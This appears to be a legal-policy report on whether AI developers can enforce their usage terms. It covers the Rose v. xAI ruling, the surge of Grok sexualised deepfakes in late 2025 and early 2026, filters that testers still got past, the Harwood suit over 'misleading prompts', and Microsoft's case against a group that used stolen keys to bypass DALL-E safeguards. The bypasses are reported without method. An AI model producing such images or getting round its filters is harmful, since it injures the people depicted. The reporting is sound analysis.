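The terms that xAI said Rose had accepted appear to be xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 2 January that year. They forbade "Espionage, hacking, defrauding, defamation, scamming, spamming, or phishing", along with sexualising children and violating a person's privacy. The same document contained the arbitration clause, so Rose would have accepted both with the same click. Judge Wise concluded that Rose lacked notice of the terms as a whole, "including xAI's arbitration provision". Nobody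 asked her to decide whether the usage rules bound him, but her reasoning seems to apply to them too, because he had the same notice of both.

If Rose had used Grok to write the fraudulent payroll email and xAI had sued him for breaking its terms, he could have raised the defence that succeeded in October. The test depends on the page and the transaction, so it applies in the same way to a clause that limits a customer's right to sue and a clause that protects strangers from fraud.

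This problem may come up in a lawsuit that xAI filed in July against a South Carolina man. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI alleges he used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. If xAI relies on its terms of service, it will have to show that he agreed to them.

The defence works only for a user who did not know about the terms. xAI listed five earlier rulings in which courts had enforced its own or its affiliates' terms, but in two of them the other side had conceded that it had seen the terms. A user can also learn of the terms after signing up. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used an automated program to collect data from Register.com's website every day. The site displayed its terms only after each query, but Verio admitted that it knew them and kept coming back, so a federal appeals court in New York held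 it to them. A chatbot developer could put a user in a similar position by emailing him the rule he has broken and a link to the terms. If he carries on, he can no longer plausibly plead ignorance, so the warning is useful as evidence even when it does not change his behaviour.

Rewriting the terms won't help if users never agreed to them. Five days after the *Rose* order, the company, which by then had merged into SpaceX and renamed itself, published a new version. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) provide that if a court rejects the clause sending disputes to Texas courts, the parties must go to arbitration there instead. But that fallback doesn't bind a user who never agreed to the terms. Choosing Texas law doesn't help much either, because the enforceability of sign-in wraps there also generally depends on whether the notice was reasonably conspicuous, according to Haynes Boone's *Arbitration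 in the Fifth* (2025). Anthropic's terms, like xAI's, state that anyone who uses the service agrees to them. In California that sentence can't bind a user who had no notice of the terms, so whether they are binding depends largely on the design of Anthropic's sign-up page.

The October terms also made the detailed usage rules harder to reach. The 2025 version listed forbidden uses and also referred to a separate acceptable use policy. The new version has a short general ban on "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities" and leaves most of the detail to the policy. To read those details, a new user has to open the terms from the sign-up page and then find another link. Courts generally allow a contract to incorporate a second document if the reference is clear and the document is easy to find, so the change is probably lawful, but it makes users even less likely to see the rules.

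Policy changes raise a separate difficulty, because developers revise their rules often and most users signed up under an older version. Under SpaceXSI's terms, continued use counts as acceptance of any change, and the company promises only to update the date at the top of the page. The Ninth Circuit held in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) that customers have no duty to keep checking a company's website for new terms. In August 2026 the appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states went further in *Trimble v. Entrata*. Tenants had ticked a box to accept the terms of an online rent payment service, but the company had reserved the power to change them at any time without notice. Over a dissent, the court ruled that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory under Maryland law because the company was free to drop it.

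A usage rule is less vulnerable to that argument, because the developer is not promising to follow the rule, and the user gets access to the model in exchange for following it. But if a developer adds a rule in November and sues someone who signed up in March, it will still need to show that he heard about the change. A pop-up may be enough. In *Chen v. X Corp.*, a New York judge held a user to updated terms because he had pressed "Got it" on a notification, although Goldman doubts that the same argument would have succeeded against a competent lawyer.

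### The debate over adhesion contracts

In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), Friedrich Kessler accepted that standard contracts save money and that competition may lead firms to pass the savings on to customers. But he worried about the power these contracts gave large firms, which he compared to feudalism. A customer who dislikes a clause cannot get better terms elsewhere if the firm has a monopoly or if all its competitors use the same clause. Kessler argued that large firms could then impose rules on the public much as a legislature does, and that courts were helping them in the name of freedom of contract.

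In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), Karl Llewellyn proposed a way to accept these contracts without pretending that customers agree to each clause in the fine print. He argued that customers agree to the few points they discussed and to the general type of deal. Beyond that, they give a "blanket assent" to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", as long as those terms don't undermine the deal itself.

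Todd Rakoff thought this was too generous to companies. In *Contracts of Adhesion: An Essay in Reconstruction* (1983), he argued that courts should presume most fine print to be unenforceable, except for terms such as the price, which customers commonly compare. The ordinary law would apply to everything else unless the company could justify departing from it.

Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) argues that standard-form contracts do two kinds of damage. They damage the idea of consent, which loses its meaning if it covers documents that people have never seen. They also damage democracy, because when millions of customers sign away their right to sue, a company has in effect cancelled a right that the legislature gave to everyone.

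Courts usually respond to such worries by insisting that customers get a fair chance to read the terms. Ben-Shahar argued in *The Myth of the 'Opportunity to Read' in Contract Law* (2009) that hardly anyone takes this chance, so improving it does customers little good, and the law should look for other ways to protect them. *Rose* fits his argument well. If xAI had put a blue link just above the buttons, Rose would probably have ignored it and gone into arbitration no better informed. The ruling saved him from a clause he had not seen only because xAI designed its page badly.

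Lemley's *Terms of Use* (2006) found that almost every court that had enforced a browsewrap did so against a business, generally a competitor of the company that wrote the terms, while almost every court that had refused was protecting a consumer. Lemley feared that judges would apply the loose approach from the business cases to everyone else.

### Whether the criticism fits rules that protect other people

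Most of these writers were thinking of clauses that leave the signer worse off, such as a limit on what he can claim when a product fails. A ban on phishing does no harm to an honest user, and it protects someone who is not a party to the contract, the employee who would have received the payroll email.

It is therefore an advantage that ordinary users can't negotiate the rules that protect outsiders. Rose might have got a better arbitration clause by negotiating, but a phisher who negotiated over phishing would be bargaining with the developer about harm to the employee, who would have no say in it.

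The phishing ban also passes Llewellyn's test, since it is neither unreasonable nor indecent. It does no damage of Radin's second kind, because it takes away no right that a legislature has granted. Under Rakoff's approach, a court might still refuse to enforce the ban as a contract term, but the ordinary law that would apply instead already forbids fraud. The developer would lose its contract claim against the phisher, but the employee could still sue him and prosecutors could still charge him.

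The criticism applies much better to other usage rules. Many developers ban customers from using their models' outputs to train a competing model, so a customer who dislikes that clause may find it in the next company's terms too, as Kessler described. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is a milder case, because the volunteer with the honest leaflet can use Claude instead. If all the main developers adopted OpenAI's rule, a few companies would decide how far people may use AI in politics, and Kessler's comparison with a legislature would be hard to dismiss.

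Even a rule that protects other people can harm the user. xAI's 2025 terms made users cover the company's costs from any violation of the terms. Users could also lose their accounts if xAI wrongly accused them, which is a real risk when honest and fraudulent requests look alike.

People who want courts to enforce xAI's ban on violating people's privacy may not want them to enforce the rest of the contract, which xAI can also use against them. Ashley St. Clair alleges that Grok generated explicit images of her. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York enforced a clause sending her case to Texas, after she conceded that she had seen the terms. Four other people who say that Grok made sexualised images of them sued in California. KQED reports that xAI asked the judge to move that case to Texas and to pause it. He declined both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit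 Paused Or Transferred*.

Courts could follow Llewellyn and hold users to rules that any reasonable person would expect, while requiring much clearer notice for a clause that is surprising or takes away a right. Under that approach, the phishing ban would bind Rose, but the arbitration clause might not. The two-part test that Judge Wise applied doesn't allow for this distinction.

The practical gap may be smaller than it looks, because serious misusers are often the people most likely to know the rules. A company that runs a network of fake websites through dozens of accounts is more like the businesses in Lemley's survey than like Rose. It may have its own lawyers or a history of closed accounts. Developers have little reason to sue the users with the best defence, who signed up once, in a hurry, and have heard nothing from the developer since.

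### Unfair terms in California and Europe

A user who agreed to the terms can still argue that a clause is too unfair to enforce, a defence called unconscionability in the United States. California courts require some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it contains, but more of one can make up for less of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it form shows some unfairness in how the contract was made. A clause is unfair in content if it is overly harsh or one-sided.

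A court is unlikely to find a ban on malware too harsh, but the enforcement clauses are more open to challenge. xAI's 2025 terms let it close an account without notice if it determined "at our sole discretion" that the user had broken a rule, and keep whatever the user had paid. A small business that had built its product on the service would have a reasonable argument that this is one-sided, although xAI could point out that the terms allowed an appeal by email. Skaggs challenged only the notice. This was simpler because, if he had never agreed to the terms, none of them would bind him and a judge would not have to assess each clause.

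The European Union has had a broader test since 1993, under its directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. A term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair and does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the parties' rights and duties significantly against them. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice told judges to ask whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. This question distinguishes quite well between usage rules, because nearly anyone would accept a ban on phishing, but far fewer would agree to let the developer close a paid account on mere suspicion and keep the money.

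The directive also lists terms that may be unfair, including clauses that let a company end a contract at its own discretion when the consumer has no such right, or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice unless it has serious grounds. Using a chatbot to defraud people would presumably count as serious grounds. If a term is ambiguous, judges must choose the reading that favours the consumer, which is a risk for a developer that bans "harmful" activity without explaining what that means.

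SpaceXSI's general terms let it suspend a user's access "for any reason", or for no reason where the law permits. For users in the EU and a few neighbouring countries, including Britain, it needs "a reasonable and valid basis", such as a breach of the acceptable use policy. These users have better protection against arbitrary bans, but the company can still remove people who break the rules.

### Refusing service without a contract

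A company that runs a model on its own servers can generally refuse a request or close an account without a contract, because it is only withdrawing its own service. The exceptions are when it has promised to continue or a law requires it to. But to recover damages from a user for breaking a promise, the company must first prove that the user made that promise.

| What the developer wants to do | Does it need a valid contract with the user? |
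|---|---|
| Refuse a request or block a reply | No |
| Close a free account | Usually not |
| Close a paid account part-way through the month and keep the fee | Probably, in order to keep the fee |
| Win damages for breach of the usage policy | Yes |

Paid accounts are harder, because a user can have a contract with the company even if the terms of service are not part of it. Rose and xAI had agreed on $30 for a month of SuperGrok. If xAI had cut him off after three days for an ordinary breach of its usage policy, he could have argued that the policy did not bind him and that xAI owed him the rest of the month. The terms ruled out refunds, but that clause would have failed along with the others. If a user were cut off for clear fraud, a judge might well find that no subscription includes a right to use the service for crime. Even if Rose had won such a claim, he could have expected to recover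 about $27, though a business customer could claim a good deal more.

Other laws also limit refusals of service. In the United States, a company may not turn customers away because of their race or religion where civil rights law applies, and developers cannot opt out of European consumer law. These limits give little help to a user who lost his account for misuse. Goldman writes that an account-termination suit by someone without a lawyer, such as the one against X in *Chen*, "has no chance of success".

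xAI had tried to deal with missing contracts before either ruling. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, reserved the right "not to contract with you" and added that anyone without a valid contract was prohibited from using the service. Taken literally, this would have made Rose and Skaggs unauthorised users of a product that xAI had invited them to sign up for. The sentence can't bind them as a contract term if they never accepted the document. xAI doesn't need it in order to close their accounts, because it can simply stop serving them. To win damages from either of them for breaking a usage rule, it would have to show that he had agreed to the rule, that he had broken it and that the breach had caused xAI a loss.

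## Grok's image editing: a written ban without a working control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request without proving that the user agreed to any terms, but it has to build a control to do so. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. xAI's written rules prohibited at least part of this throughout that period.

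### What xAI's policy covered

In its acceptable use policy of January 2025, xAI (2025) forbade "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and "The sexualization or exploitation of children". Users who broke the policy could lose their accounts.

The ban on sexualising children is clear. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating the ban. The ban on pornographic likenesses is harder to apply. Many users asked Grok to put women in bikinis. Doing this without a woman's agreement is degrading, but the picture probably isn't pornographic. xAI also banned violating a person's privacy, which might cover such a picture, though users would have to work that out.

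The policy lists what users may not do, so strictly speaking Grok could not violate it. xAI did not promise in the policy that Grok would refuse prohibited requests. The company later argued in court that the users who wrote the prompts were liable for the images.

xAI's wording was looser than that of some competitors. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five developers' terms as they stood in November 2025. Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek had specific rules against sexually explicit content, while OpenAI and xAI did not. But loose wording can't explain much of what followed. OpenAI had no such rule either, and experts quoted by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, considered the public spread of these images on X unique.

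### From a new button to millions of images

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, traces Grok's non-consensual deepfakes to summer 2025. xAI launched a feature for editing any picture already on X on 29 December, according to PPC Land (2026). Users could press a button on somebody else's photo, or send a request to @grok, the chatbot's account, which posted the edited picture publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

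@grok published 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, took these counts from a company that collects posts on X. The ban on sexualising children applied in both periods, but by the second, users had a new tool and the owner was publicising it. Users could also see @grok fulfilling other people's requests, so they had little reason to think anyone would stop them.

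There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexual. For the first, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that @grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

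The other estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to roughly three million out of about 4.6 million images. The group also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

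The figure for children is the less certain of the two. It rests on only 101 images, so from sampling error alone the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could move it further. Legal definitions of child sexual abuse material also vary, and the group counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, so its figure is not a count of illegal images. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the group also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Neither estimate therefore shows how often users broke xAI's policy.

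A third analysis, by the French non-profit AI Forensics, gives some support to the general picture. Lawfare quotes its finding that 53 per cent of @grok's images contained people in minimal attire. The analysis also found that 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily in a sexual way.

### The restrictions and what testers could still do

X began with a warning. At the start of January its Safety account announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Technical restrictions followed over the next few weeks:

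- **4 January:** xAI says that it added filters to reject requests for sexualised content involving minors.
- **8 or 9 January (reports differ):** X limited @grok's image generation to paying subscribers.
- **14 January:** X announced that @grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too.
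- **20 January:** xAI says that it strengthened its safeguards against nude images and further restricted sexualised clothing.

X also said that it would block such images by location in places where the law forbids them, according to PBS.

The block of 14 January worked in part. Conger and colleagues found that @grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block also did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On 16 January The Guardian reported that its journalists used photographs of real women to make short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted the videos on X without any sign of moderation.

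Reuters could still get deepfake nudes from Grok in early February, according to Social Media Today. The most consequential test came on 9 March, when Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, uploaded a photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video back. Grok did not check whether that person had consented. According to the judgment, xAI and X had written to Offlimits that same day denying that Grok could make such content (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

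Months later, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent. xAI then removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

None of these tests gives a failure rate. One successful attempt disproves xAI's claim of impossibility, but even a filter that stopped 99 requests in 100 would fail a test like this if the tester kept trying. To measure how well the filters worked, someone would have to send Grok the same large set of requests before and after each change and count the refusals.

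For images of children, outsiders can hardly run that experiment, because making the images may be a crime. PPC Land reports that xAI and X admitted in court that they had not tried prompts specifying an age under 18, and said that doing so was prohibited. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material. Without legal permission for such testing or a safe substitute, the company's most serious rule is also the one whose enforcement is hardest to check.

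### What brought the numbers down

Output rose fourteenfold while the written ban was in force, so the ban did not stop the people who took part in the surge. It may have deterred others, but image counts cannot show that.

There is no evidence that X's warning reduced output either. X issued it during the surge, and the published totals do not separate the days before it from the days after. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January that little had been done to stop the images, even though xAI had said it would suspend users.

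Several features of X's warning suggest that its effect would be weak. In the Australian trials, the warning filled the screen when someone clicked on a forbidden link. X's warning was a post from a company account, which a person typing a request to @grok may never have seen. Anyone who did see it could also see @grok granting similar requests from other people. X also directed its threat at those who made "illegal content", a term many users may not have thought applied to a picture of someone in a bikini.

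The restriction to paying subscribers reduced output. Conger and colleagues call the reduction significant but do not quantify it. Much of it probably happened simply because the vast majority of users lost access, as Fortune (2026) reported. Output would have dropped even if the remaining users had carried on as before. The restriction also shut out people who only wanted to make harmless edits.

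The restriction might also have made abusers easier to identify, since subscribers have card details on file. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune he found this unconvincing because people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods.

The block on revealing clothing was better targeted, because it stopped most images of one kind without affecting ordinary editing. But how much it reduced the total is unknown, because both main estimates use images from before it took effect. The center's sample ended on 8 January and the newspaper's on 7 January.

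Some of the decline on X may also have come from users moving to the Grok app, where they could make the same pictures without being counted, since the counts cover only what @grok posted in public. Others may have lost interest. The evidence therefore supports ranking technical limits well ahead of warnings and the written rule, but it does not support putting a percentage on the effect of any of them.

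### Courts and regulators

Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to act. They blocked the whole Grok service over the weekend of 10 January, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a temporary measure.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI, the company that makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it found a separate gap in X's age checks for pornography, which X fixed. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The investigation remains open with no provisional finding, though Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

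The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) called for firm enforcement in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, xAI had very few people to turn its policy into working safeguards for a service with tens of millions of users.

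Ireland's data protection authority opened an investigation in February, and CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that its British counterpart is investigating too.

Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly and went to court in Amsterdam. On 26 March, about five weeks after it filed, a judge ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to stop producing child sexual abuse material there. The judge also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continue. Each of the three companies involved faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The ruling is preliminary and does not finally decide liability.

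The court rejected xAI's argument that liability lay with the users. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, summarises the court's position that X and xAI must prevent unlawful results even though other people write the prompts. The companies had also failed to show that their safeguards worked. On this reasoning, a company that controls a model cannot meet its own duty by writing a usage policy that makes users responsible for their behaviour.

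The European Union has since written a similar idea into law. A ban on AI tools that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, so a prohibition in the terms of service alone would presumably not be enough. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of a safeguard.

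Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the ones it already had. The Grok case gives her some support, since the Commission has been investigating for ten months. But the duties she wants enforced apply to very large platforms, not to a small company that sells a nudification app.

### Forbidden content and forbidden purposes

xAI was in a much better position than a developer trying to catch the phishing email about payroll. The photograph, the request and the edited picture all passed through its servers, and its own account published the result. It did not need to know what the user planned to do next, because the harm was in the picture. A rule of this kind forbids content, and a developer can build it into the model or into a filter around it.

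The rule against phishing forbids a purpose, and the text of the payroll email does not reveal that purpose. Henderson and Lemley write that in many such cases "it is simply impossible to introduce a reasonable technical safeguard". Better filters would have helped a great deal with Grok's pictures, but they cannot detect a purpose that is not evident in the request.

Most rules are a mixture of the two. A developer can usually see some of the relevant facts and has to guess the rest.

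| Rule | What the developer can see | What it may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| No undressing of real people | The photo, the request and the edited picture | Whether the person exists and has consented |
| No sexualised images of children | The request and the picture | The person's age, if the face is ambiguous |
| No phishing | The text of the email | Who will send it and where the link leads |
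| No medical advice without a professional | The question and the answer | Whether a professional will check the answer |
| No sustained cruelty to the model | The whole conversation | Very little, though it must decide what counts as cruelty |

A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by forbidding more, as Anthropic does by banning all explicit content. X's block of 14 January likewise covered edits that put real people in revealing clothing, whether or not they consented. The drawback is that a woman cannot use Grok to see how she would look in a swimsuit she is thinking of buying.

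xAI has generally gone the other way and allowed a good deal of sexual content, including through a "spicy" setting for images and video. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line "will have a more complex problem with more gray areas". Its filters have to tell a permitted sexual image from a forbidden one, and the two may differ only in whether the person is real.

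Even a strict rule has borderline cases. A developer that blocks bikinis must decide whether to block leotards too, which would affect people editing pictures of gymnasts. Some users will also look for wording that gets past a filter. A filter that checks the finished picture as well as the request is harder to get around, because the picture still has to show what the user wants.

Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for professional advice that their developers' terms restricted. The developers may not want their models to refuse in this case, so the answers may not show a failed control. Davidson and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all prohibited using their services for professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, without suitable professional input. OpenAI's terms added that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any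 health condition.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month, though its terms classed healthcare as a high-risk use that required human oversight. Davidson and colleagues see a tension between these terms and products.

The two are compatible if the rule governs what happens after the model answers. It allows a nurse to ask about a drug interaction and check the reply with a pharmacist, but prohibits someone from running an unsupervised online clinic on the same replies. The model would have to refuse both people or neither, and refusing both would deprive the nurse of a useful answer. The developer therefore leaves the rule in the contract, where it may serve mainly to determine who is responsible if something goes wrong.

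Anthropic's 2026 rule against sustained cruelty to its models is far easier to enforce, because Claude can end the conversation. Nobody has to identify the user, prove that he accepted the terms or predict what he will do with the output. He can open another conversation, but he has to start over. A refusal by Grok would not have required those steps either. The user could have gone to another tool, but @grok would not have published that picture.

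### Harms that no filter foresaw

Developers can reasonably defend having policies much wider than their controls, because a broad written rule lets a company act on misuse that the designers of its filters did not anticipate. xAI's 2025 policy did not mention bikinis or undressing, but it told users to "be a good human" and not to harm people. The company could have relied on that to suspend someone who had tormented a classmate with edited pictures, even without a clause describing exactly what he had done.

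xAI says that it does act against users. According to a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, 凤凰网科技's *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容* (2026), xAI stated in a July lawsuit against a user that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. It also said that it had sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. The report does not break the suspensions down by type of violation, so they can't show how many people lost their accounts over the pictures on X.

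But suspending the person who harassed the classmate does not delete the pictures other students have already saved. A broad rule also gives users little warning of what is forbidden, and it lets a company punish conduct it merely dislikes. Such a rule adds less power than it seems to, since the company could usually close a free account without citing any rule.

The policy still contains the broad clause, but the company has added more specific wording. Since August 2026, the policy of SpaceXSI (2026), as xAI is now called, has forbidden "Undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. This covers the bikini pictures much more clearly than the 2025 wording did. In this case, the written rule came seven months after the technical block on @grok. The new wording can also serve as a specification for the next filter, because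 an engineer can test whether Grok undresses the person in a photograph, whereas "be a good human" is too vague to test.

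## Lawsuits by xAI and Microsoft over misuse of their models

A developer can suspend an account in seconds, but suing the account's owner takes months and a lot of money. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had asked a court for money or an order to enforce its terms. They thought this was "likely for good reason", because a judge might find the terms unenforceable.

In July 2026 xAI asked for both in a lawsuit against a man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Microsoft had sued a group in December 2024 over misuse of an image model on its servers. That lawsuit came before Henderson and Lemley's article, but it is not a counterexample because it includes no claim for breach of contract.

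### xAI v. Harwood

xAI filed its 12-page complaint in federal court in Texas on 14 July 2026. The defendant is Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina. According to Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors and tried to get Grok to turn them into sexually explicit deepfakes. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Maruf, reporting for CNN, adds that they arrested three other men as well.

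According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that Harwood used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, and that Grok refused some of his prompts. xAI says that it tightened Grok's filters twice in January, but if the complaint is right, Harwood was still trying to generate deepfakes four weeks after the second change. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes xAI's explanation that he "designed misleading prompts". The press reports don't break down his attempts by date, so the later ones may all have failed.

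Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reproduces four rules that xAI accuses Harwood of breaking. They forbid violating a person's privacy, depicting people pornographically, sexualising or exploiting children, and "undressing or nudifying real persons". The rule on undressing was not in the policy of January 2025, but xAI was already quoting it in July 2026, a month before the current version took effect. If xAI added the rule after February, Harwood had not agreed to it when he used Grok. This would probably make little difference, because the three older rules cover the worst of what xAI alleges. xAI must also show that he agreed to its terms at all, which it failed to do with Rose and Skaggs.

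xAI is seeking unspecified damages and an order permanently barring Harwood from Grok. Techdirt reports that the company also wants him to pay for any lawsuits his alleged victims bring against it, citing an indemnity clause in its terms that makes users cover its costs.

The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, who also has an earlier xAI suit, listed in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair*. That suit accuses Ashley St. Clair of breaching the terms of service by suing the company in New York. Harwood is therefore not the first user xAI has sued over its terms, but Stanciuc understands the Harwood case to be the first an AI company has brought against a user over what the company's own system produced. The July reports are based on the complaint, so they give xAI's account of events and not Harwood's.

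### Whether xAI is shifting the blame

The complaint opens with a screenshot of a January post in which Musk, like X's Safety account, warned people not to make illegal content with Grok. It also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". In Techdirt's article, Mike Masnick objects to this description coming from a company whose owner had joined in the craze for making images of people in bikinis. He thinks xAI is suing a user for doing what xAI made possible, and hopes to limit the damage from a story that keeps getting worse.

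xAI certainly has an interest in persuading judges that users are responsible. It faces several lawsuits from people who say that Grok made sexual images of them. In November the company, by then called SpaceXSI, denied liability in one of these, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The court in Amsterdam had already rejected its attempt to leave liability with users.

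xAI may still have a good claim against Harwood despite this. If he did what xAI alleges, he broke its rules about as seriously as anyone can, and courts could hold both him and the company responsible. The picture Musk shared was of himself in a bikini, which is very different from abuse material.

Masnick's criticism is stronger against the indemnity. A victim who sues xAI is mostly complaining about xAI's own conduct, such as releasing an image editor without adequate filters. If the indemnity covers that, xAI can pass the cost of its own mistakes to a user. But if Texas law governs the contract, a company can recover the cost of its own negligence only if the clause expressly says so and is conspicuous. A general promise to cover losses from "any violation of these terms" may not be enough.

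### Microsoft and the resale of stolen access

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for business customers on its cloud service, Azure. In 2024 these included the image generator DALL·E. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used stolen keys to reach the image model, got around its filters and made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that the group found keys that customers had left exposed in public sources, and resold the access with detailed instructions. The images included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

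Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* lists the four federal statutes it relied on, along with two kinds of claim under Virginia law. The amended complaint divides them into seven claims:

| Legal basis | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered its computers without authorisation and caused more than $5,000 of loss |
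| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, on breaking digital locks | They bypassed the keys and filters that control access to its copyrighted software |
| The same act, on supplying tools to break locks | They made and distributed software and services for doing this |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | The images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, aimed at organised crime | They ran a continuing enterprise based on fraud |
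| Trespass to chattels (Virginia law) | They interfered with its computers |
| Tortious interference (Virginia law) | They disrupted its contracts with customers by spending those customers' money |

Microsoft's complaint stayed under seal until January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Sealing a complaint lets a company seize equipment before its opponents can move it. By 10 January, about three weeks after Microsoft sued, the court had authorised Microsoft to take over a website that the group depended on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

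On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four of the people it accuses of developing or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified someone in Illinois, but dropped its claims against that person for the time being in case prosecutors brought charges.

Microsoft says that when the case became public, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs online. Microsoft takes this as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact", but it is better evidence that the suit frightened people than that it made them stop misusing the models.

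Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's later summary of its work against cybercrime, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue. It reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, but no arrest, damages award or final judgment for Storm-2139. Suits against distant or unidentified people can end without anyone appearing in court for the defense. In a 2021 *Order*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two defendants the company had never named.

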